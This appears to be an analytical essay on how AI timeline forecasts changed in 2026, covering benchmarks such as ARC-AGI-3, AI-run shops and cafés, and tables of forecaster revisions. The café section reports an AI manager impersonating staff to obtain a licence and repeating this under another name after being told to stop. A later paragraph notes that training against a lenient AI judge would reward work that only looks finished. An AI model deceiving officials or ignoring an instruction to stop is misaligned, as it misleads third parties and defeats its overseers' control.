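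However, the test is closer to a computer game than to a business. The best strategy is to bargain suppliers down to almost nothing and sell only high-margin items, such as family-sized bags of crisps, but the models seldom work this out. Some newer models have also scored lower because their developers trained them not to use the ruthless tactics that earn the most, so a lower score doesn't always mean less ability. The designers estimated the $60,000 figure rather than measuring it in an experiment with people.

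### Real projects, a shop and a café

The AI Village project gives groups of AI models real assignments, such as raising money or organising an event. In one to two years they raised $2,000 for charity, drew 23 people to a gathering in a San Francisco park and signed up 98 newsletter subscribers. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing and needed human help to recover. Wiblin thought the current ones were a lot better but still spent too much time planning instead of doing the work.

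Andon Labs went further and put AI in charge of two real businesses. An AI called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack, and found electricity and broadband suppliers. It applied to the police for permission to put tables outside, using a floor plan it had made up. It also posed as an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence, and after someone told it to stop, it tried again under a different employee's name. It sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and it once bought 120 eggs although the café has no way to cook them.

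In its first two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. A San Francisco shop run by Luna, an AI that uses Claude, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handles daily operations fairly well but almost entirely neglects long-term strategy.

Wiblin counted Andon Labs' businesses as his one major piece of evidence this year for a later date. They are also the least controlled of the experiments. There are only two, most new cafés fail under human owners as well, and nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager. They therefore provide little evidence of how much worse AI is than an average person, though Mona's conduct over the licence would get most managers dismissed. Wiblin said that if AI-run shops began competing successfully with human-run ones, he would take it as strong evidence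 that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

### The tests from April 2025

Besiroglu's test was whether an AI could play an unfamiliar Steam game to the end. The closest standard test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

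Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The foundation compares models using the lower score, 62.7%, which comes from its standard harness and treats every company's model alike. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a game. That score is still informative, because a company that deployed the model could use those features too. It suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was keeping track of what had happened, not working out the rules.

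This is remarkable progress at learning unfamiliar games, and it partly meets the test that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil agreed on in 2023, that an AI trained on one kind of game should quickly learn another. It is still unclear whether AI can pass Besiroglu's own test, because a commercial game can last dozens of hours and may require quick reactions to moving images, and ARC-AGI-3 tests neither. In July the Center for AI Safety still listed playtesting a real-time game among the jobs that AI could not do.

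Erdil's other example was booking a flight, which he expected AI to manage by the end of 2025. Patel replied that everything else people do on a computer consists of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil answered that, by the same logic, everything people do in the world is just moving parts of their bodies, and that the difficulty lies in combining these simple actions.

A test in February 2026 suggests that AI still had trouble with individual tasks within a job. An Epoch AI researcher asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack and to Epoch AI's own website, a dull task that takes him two hours. Claude could not copy the whole text, so it scrolled through the article and read screenshots. ChatGPT's browser agent moved the main text but made up the footnotes. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole task by the end of 2026 and a 50%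 chance by about mid-2028.

Booking a flight is simpler than that, and an agent may well manage it on an ordinary website. It is still unclear whether agents could do it reliably by Erdil's date.

A more useful measure is how far AI's computer use lags behind its coding. According to the Epoch AI researcher, METR found that time horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, so a five-hour horizon in software would correspond to three to seven and a half minutes on these tasks. But both were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at that rate AI's computer use would be about three years behind its coding.

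### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

Heavy training on checkable tasks may also improve performance on work that no program can check, or it may produce models that are superhuman at coding but still mediocre at running a small business. Wiblin considers this uncertainty one of the main reasons some people in AI expect superintelligence in 2028 and others expect it 15 to 25 years from now. He thought the laboratories might have measured the effect.

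The 2026 results give some evidence that skill carries over to open-ended work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where judges assess freelance projects by a client's standards rather than an automatic test, rose sixfold in nine months. The index did not exist in April 2025, so nobody had forecast its scores, but someone who thought AI still lacked several major abilities would hardly have expected so large a rise. However, the rise could have other causes. Developers may have trained their models directly on design and office work, and the agents had better tools and larger budgets. Outsiders cannot separate these effects.

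METR's November tests point the other way, as AI did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. The laboratories also have less financial reason to work on fuzzy skills such as writing than on software engineering. The Epoch AI researcher counted about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States with median pay of $133,000, and 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, which makes the wage bill for software engineers about nine times as large.

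The AI judge that overrated GPT-5.5's projects gives reason to doubt that AI graders can make open-ended work checkable. A laboratory that trained a model against such a judge would reward work that looks finished, including pictures that hide a broken 3D model. The Mechanize founders made a similar point about grading in 2025. Human graders avoid some of this, but they take an hour or more for each comparison, which is far too slow for large-scale training.

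It is also hard to tell whether the gap is narrowing. Wiblin pointed out that nobody has a common unit for the two kinds of work, so it is unclear what it would mean for AI to get 20% better at clean tasks and 10% better at messy ones. METR's comparison of computer use and coding uses a common unit and showed a roughly constant ratio between them up to early 2026. But most of its computer tasks had clear goals, so the comparison covers only part of the gap.

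Forecasts of full automation around 2045 depend heavily on how well skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work. If it carries over well, ordinary progress on checkable tasks would be enough, and AI would be able to do open-ended work within a few years. If METR's trend continues, AI could do month-long software tasks between the end of 2027 and spring 2030. A three-year lag would put comparable open-ended work in the early 2030s, and a median forecast of 2045 would look at least ten years too late. Even then, AI would need to become reliable enough to work without people, which could add several years.

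If skill at one kind of work carries over poorly to others, AI companies would have to collect training data and find ways to grade the work for each kind of job, or invent a training method that needs far fewer examples. They might not have much time to do this before progress slows. Wiblin expects the industry to be using a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030, after which computing power for training could not grow as fast. Any abilities still missing by then would arrive more slowly, and a date in the 2040s for full automation would be quite reasonable.

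The low scores on realistic work support Erdil, but they are rising quickly, which supports his opponents. The speed of the rise should count for more than the low scores in a forecast about the next two decades, because a forecaster in 2025 already knew that AI was bad at this work. It would count for even more if the rise continued through several more releases with the same tools and budget. The shops matter because nobody has shown comparable progress at managing a business over months, which is the part of the argument that Erdil's date most depends on.

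### Physical work

Full automation of labour also requires machines that can do physical work, which the tests above leave out. GDPval covers mostly digital occupations, and the Remote Labor Index excludes jobs such as local photography. The AI-run café depends on two human baristas. By the estimate Erdil used for his revenue threshold, jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. More than half of US wages therefore go to jobs that the milestone he dated to 2045 does not cover.

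Moravec's paradox predicts that this work will be hard to automate. Erdil told Patel that software that responds to one kind of image or video is far from having general skill at seeing and moving, and that good training data does not exist for many human skills. The internet has an enormous amount of text for language models to learn from, but much less data on what a barista's hands are doing.

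Companies must also build robots in large numbers before the robots can replace many workers, whereas they can copy a program as soon as they have the chips to run it. AI that did all remote work could help design the robots and run the factories, which might shorten the delay considerably, but it would still need factories, materials and tests in real kitchens and on building sites. A forecaster could therefore use the evidence from 2026 to bring the date for automating remote work forward by ten years, and the date for full automation of labour by much less.

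## Check who revised a forecast, when and why

Evidence from 2026 could justify moving the date for full automation of remote work ten years earlier, but hardly any forecaster has published a change that large. Most published changes are of a year or two and concern the automation of coding or AI research. Some forecasters also postponed their dates during 2025, then brought them forward again within a few months.

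| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | 2028 (April 2025) | Late 2029 (December 2025) | Later | Mainly a new forecasting model |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | 2030 (April 2025) | Early 2032 (December 2025) | Later | Mainly a new forecasting model |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | Sooner | Faster growth in METR's time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |
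| Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 (April 2026) | Sooner | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Slightly earlier (August 2026) | Sooner | Two new methods of estimating the date |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | About 15% | Just under 30% (early 2026) | Sooner | AI did better than he expected, above all on large checkable projects |
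| Cotra | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 | 10% (January 2026) | 10% (March 2026) | None | Doubts about the figure, then Opus 4.6 |
| Karpathy | AI agents that work well | About ten years away (October 2025) | No new date (December 2025) | Sooner | New coding agents |
| Wiblin | AGI | No exact date (January 2026) | About a year sooner (July 2026) | Sooner | Useful agents, revenue and faster research, among others |
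| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | AI that outperforms people at every task | 2047 | 2042 | Sooner | None, since each respondent has their own |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett | Full automation of remote work | Around 2045 for Erdil (April 2025) | None published | None | None |

The April 2025 dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland are for slightly harder milestones than the Automated Coder, such as the superhuman coder. An easier milestone should come earlier, so their forecasts moved a little more in December 2025 than the table shows.

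Some well-known changes of mind come without a new date to compare with the old one. Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and AI researcher, called AI agents slop in October 2025 and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin tells the story as an example of how quickly opinion turned, but Karpathy was writing about his programming tools the second time, and he gave no new date.

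Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that the world was around the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2019 and 2021, which seems to mean he once gave only about a 10% chance of AI getting this far this soon. He added that forecasts of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. This is a weaker claim than a median forecast of one to four years, because METR's trend is also consistent with dates around 2040 after allowing for the gap between software tasks and other work.

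Patel and Ord influenced other people's forecast dates through their arguments. Patel's 2025 interviews spread the view that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually from experience, or gained some other major improvement. Ord's work on the cost of reasoning gave people another reason to expect a slowdown. When coding agents suddenly became much more useful in December 2025, Wiblin could see no progress on any of the obstacles raised in the interviews. This is a reason for caution about forecasts built on lists of missing abilities, including Besiroglu's, though the evidence covers only well-specified work.

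### Silence from the founders of Mechanize

Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett do not appear to have published a new date since the spring of 2025. Erdil and colleagues gave no year in their May 2025 essay on automating software engineering, and Mechanize gave none in its launch announcement. Mechanize's *Introducing GBA Eval*, which presents the Game Boy emulator test, argues for careful grading of long tasks and does not revise the founders' forecast.

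This silence is neither a revision nor a reaffirmation of 2045. Rerunning Erdil's revenue method with Nvidia's latest results gives an earlier year, but he may no longer trust the method or may have changed his estimate of the slowdown. He and Besiroglu also haven't said publicly how they regard the tests they named to Patel. AI has since passed one of those tests, which was for a reasoning model to produce an interesting piece of mathematics.

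A forecaster who keeps the same date for 20 months has in effect moved the forecast slightly earlier. Suppose Erdil had given full automation a 5% chance of arriving by December 2026, a figure he never published. Since it has not arrived, he would have to spread that 5% over the remaining years, and his median would move to the date where his original forecast reached 52.5%. He had put 20% on the decade to 2045, or about 2% a year, so the extra 2.5 points would take about 15 months. If he had learned nothing except that time had passed, he would now give a date in 2046.

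### FutureSearch's tracker

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the median forecasts of 13 people, FutureSearch and the Metaculus community at four dates between 2023 and April 2026. It is the best single record of who revised their forecasts, and it includes Erdil and Besiroglu.

Most of these forecasters moved their forecasts to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025, though FutureSearch names Besiroglu as an exception. Erdil also moved to an earlier date, but his 2023 forecast of about 40 years, or about 2063, is well past the end of the chart's axis at 2046. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved to later dates, and only Todd moved to an earlier one. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, including the tracker's author.

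That last finding covers only the people who updated their forecasts. It is consistent with Erdil and Besiroglu keeping their dates unchanged, and it doesn't show how many others looked at the same evidence and saw no reason to publish anything.

The tracker also includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts with uncertainty ranges and roughly similar definitions. FutureSearch prefers these forecasters because it thinks they have the best track records, and most famous people in AI don't give precise dates or don't revise them. But someone who expects AGI in 50 years has little reason to publish a new median every quarter, so this rule probably favours people with short timelines.

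The forecasters are not independent either. At least four of the 15 entries (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch) come from people who worked on the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. They read each other's work and sometimes defer to it. In August, for example, Kokotajlo chose a slower estimate of how fast AI was speeding up coding, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the pace was slower than he did. Several forecasts moving in the same direction after one model release are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

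Under the shared definition, AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that applying this definition to some of the forecasters is a stretch. Erdil's milestone is harder because it covers all remote work, but it does not require AI to be cheaper. The tracker also rounds each forecast to one of its four dates, so a January 2026 forecast can appear as late 2025.

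FutureSearch's author felt able to guess the direction of the next update and took this as a sign to update right away. This reasoning works for the probability of an event by a fixed date. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and expects to say 40% next month, the figure should already be close to 40%. Median dates don't follow the rule exactly, because they move later as long as the event hasn't happened.

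### The shift of 2025 and how the press read it

The first reasoning models made short timelines popular in early 2025. In the second half of the year, many forecasts became longer than they had been before those models appeared, according to Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), which he recorded on 29 January. He explained that the models had improved greatly at mathematics, logic and code but did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told him that this had lengthened his own forecast. One plausible route to very rapid progress had been for skill at checkable tasks to carry over to other work, and he now thought events had basically ruled that out.

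Coding agents had already begun to change people's opinions by then, and Wiblin later joked that the episode might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later for a different reason. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind its forecasts, and the new one gave later dates. One of the group's forecasters wrote that he had moved later because the model's answer clashed with his intuitive sense of where AI was heading, and he thought his intuitions were probably wrong. Trusting a carefully built model over an intuition is reasonable, but a revision made for that reason is weak evidence that AI progressed slowly in 2025.

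The press mostly treated the change as a failed prediction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the group had expected autonomous AI research by 2027 and now placed it in the early 2030s, with superintelligence around 2034. But 2027 was the mode of the group's forecast, the single most likely year, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were already later.

A forecast's mode, its most likely year, is often years earlier than its median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total probability passes 50%.

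In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project explained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the most likely date in its old forecast with the date its new model gave at median settings. The newspapers had also implied that the default settings on the project's website were Kokotajlo's, when they were Lifland's, which give later dates. The project listed a Guardian headline reporting that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity.

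Together, these mistakes made the forecast appear to slip by about four years, from 2027 to 2031, and at least one reader of the group's own site read it that way. Comparing each forecaster's median with his earlier median gives a delay of one to two years. The group accepted that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians prominently, and it changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

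### New data and new judgements in 2026

Events played a larger part in the April 2026 revision. The AI Futures Project added results for newly tested models and switched to METR's newer task suite, which suggested that AI time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo also relaxed his requirement for an Automated Coder.

Assuming a constant doubling time gives a rough estimate of how much each change contributed. From a 70-minute horizon, reaching his old requirement of three years of work takes about 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at his old pace of 5.5 months each. Reaching the new requirement of one year takes 10.7 doublings, or 59 months at the old pace and 43 at his new pace of four months. The lower requirement therefore shortens the time by nine months and the faster pace by another 16, so about a third of the 25-month reduction comes from a changed judgement about the horizon required.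 His actual forecast moved by only about a year and a half because doublings get faster over time in his model.

The group also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept saying that automated AI research would come even sooner. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then, so the fact that some people there do expect it must count slightly in favour. These researchers know more than outsiders do, but their employers benefit from the prediction.

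Greenblatt's forecast rose partly because of new evidence and partly because he changed the definition. In an early 2026 post published by Redwood Research, he gave a 30% chance that AI research would reach "parity" by the end of 2028, meaning that a company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% for full automation, where firing them would slow the work by only about 5%. His earlier figure of 15% was for a milestone closer to full automation, so it is fairer to compare it with the 26%. That increase doubles the odds, which means he thought the new evidence was about twice as likely if AI research will be automated by then as if it won't.

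He also warned that his numbers were unstable. In the week before publishing, he had moved moderately towards longer timelines just by thinking more. A change of a few months in anyone's median may come from similar reconsideration.

In January Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does, told her this seemed high. Her confidence in the number fell, but after Opus 4.6 she again thought it was about right, and she never changed the published forecast. She considered automation much more likely within three to five years than within the year, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled out its happening soon. Anthropic's index showed no fully automated research in August, so full automation very probably won't happen this year, as she expected.

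### The speed-up method of August 2026

In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates only slightly earlier but changed its method a lot. Its main input had been METR's time horizons, and forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now relies most on how much AI speeds up engineers.

The speed-up method extrapolates the extra speed that AI adds. If engineers work *u* times as fast as they would without AI, the extra speed is *u* − 1. Suppose it doubles every *d* months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of *U*. The wait is then

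*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a required speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1). The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs he considered, counting from August 2026 and keeping the required speed-up at 20.

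| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.7 times | 5 months | August 2028 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for the unusually large jump at Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time. The lowest speed-up comes from a METR study that found gains of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Even starting from this low speed-up delays the Automated Coder by only about two years, because the method assumes that the extra speed keeps doubling.

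A long-timeline forecaster would dispute that assumption. If AI first speeds up the easy parts of programming and then stalls on the parts that need judgement, the extra speed will stop doubling before it reaches 19. The full model does allow for some coding tasks being much harder to automate than others, and it puts the required speed-up nearer 32, which adds three or four months to Kokotajlo's date.

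The group's members then adjusted the model's answers by hand. Brendan Halstead, who forecasts alongside Kokotajlo and Lifland, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar correction in 2025, when his model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder and he said 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to right, but this is still a forecast because the milestone has not been reached.

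The August forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as technically possible. Until then, the group had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for a government slowdown, and its members had assumed different things. If regulation or a voluntary pause delays the Automated Coder, the delay won't count against the August forecasts. Greenblatt allows for ordinary regulation but mostly not for aggressive attempts to slow AI down.

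Kokotajlo's view has probably changed again since August. He later said that the intelligence explosion now seems to be coming in 2027, which suggests an earlier date but is not a new median.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project also compares the pace of events with its scenario. In April it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would bring the Automated Coder in 2028. By August its estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 75%, it puts the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

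The scenario places the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after it was published. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 23 months become 35, which moves the date to March 2028. At 70% the date would be around January 2028, and at 90% around June 2027.

Some of the rise from 65% comes from how the group scored its own predictions. In August it dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the calculation, and it estimated the speed-up of AI research separately for public and internal models. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which makes progress on that measure look further behind.

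Kokotajlo and his colleagues were right that coding automation would be the main development of early 2026. They were also roughly right that Chinese models would lag the best American ones by about six months. The gap is around four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though they think that figure is probably too small. Their scenario wrongly had the Chinese government consolidating its AI companies into one effort in mid-2026. Their largest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, which one survey suggests has barely risen, although they suspect they chose a poor measure.

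The grading is useful because few forecasters write predictions specific enough to check. But it covers the period before AI automates coding, when the scenario and Erdil's view differ least, so the pace so far can't show which is right about what happens afterward.

### Wiblin's verdict

Wiblin's own forecast for AGI came about one year closer during the first half of 2026, and he thinks this is fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely. His five reasons for moving sooner were:

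- useful AI agents arrived about a year before he might have guessed
- AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone had expected
- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its work
- Mythos put capabilities about three months ahead of schedule
- inference scaling turned out to cost less than he had feared

AI's poor record at running businesses shifted his view in the opposite direction. He had expected METR's trend to continue, so its continuing did not change his view.

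He was most precise about how his view had changed on the automation of AI research. In January, he would have been shocked by full automation in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible in 2029 or 2030. In July, he would have been shocked by it in 2026, could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028 if current trends continued. He recorded this on 3 July, before OpenAI's large release of mathematics and METR's investigation at Anthropic, so his view may have changed since.

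He still saw a very real chance that the transition would be slower and last until the mid-2030s. He gave four reasons why long timelines remain possible.

1. **Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people.** It may need to match a company's most brilliant researchers, or it may manage by being adequate at some parts of the job while working very fast in very large numbers. Wiblin felt no closer to an answer than a year earlier.
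2. **Current models may lack abilities that are crucial for general intelligence and very hard to train with current methods.** His candidates are learning from few examples in unfamiliar situations, and original insight.
3. **Training on checkable tasks may improve other work only a little.**
4. **Automating AI research may not speed it up much, because experiments need chips.** Anthropic might replace all of its staff with AI and find that progress merely doubles, or it might rise tenfold or twentyfold.

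Erdil and Besiroglu had made versions of all four arguments in 2025, so a forecaster who moved a year sooner still considers the main premises of the case for 2045 open questions.

### Whether dates for coding moved more than dates for everything else

In its April update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for the Automated Coder and for "top-expert-dominating AI" by about a year and a half each. The later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the forecasters had updated only on coding, their date for the Automated Coder should have moved much more than their date for the later milestone.

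The two dates moved by the same amount mostly because of how the group forecasts. In its model, the earlier milestone leads to the later one because AI speeds up AI research, so a faster trend in coding brings both dates forward. The new evidence in April was nearly all about coding. One reader of the AI Futures Project's update understood its charts to give a 50% chance of reaching the later milestone by July 2029, and asked whether the group really expected AI to design a machine with hundreds of parts as well as an expert engineer by then.

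Greenblatt said he changed his forecasts most for the automation of AI research and big software projects that are easy to check. He also gave a much later median for a broader milestone that includes manufacturing, mining and the ability to win wars. The dates below come from forecasts that have no like-for-like revision.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
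| Cotra, early 2026 | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 |
| Cotra, early 2026 | Parity in everything needed to produce AI | Mid-2032 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Parity in everything needed to produce AI and win wars | Late 2034 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
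| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Cotra's and Greenblatt's dates for the broader milestones are two and a half to nearly four years after their dates for AI research, but these gaps don't show how long either of them expects the step to take. Greenblatt estimated that if AI research reaches parity before 2035, top-expert-dominating AI will most likely follow in about 1.75 years, yet his medians for the two are about 3.5 years apart. The medians are further apart than the typical wait because each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances add up.

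The institute's panel gives dates close to Erdil's, and its ordinary medians would be later. A date around 2045 is therefore unusual mainly among professional AI forecasters. The AI Impacts surveys cover a broader population of researchers, and their latest date, 2042, is three years earlier than Erdil's, even though the question also covers physical tasks.
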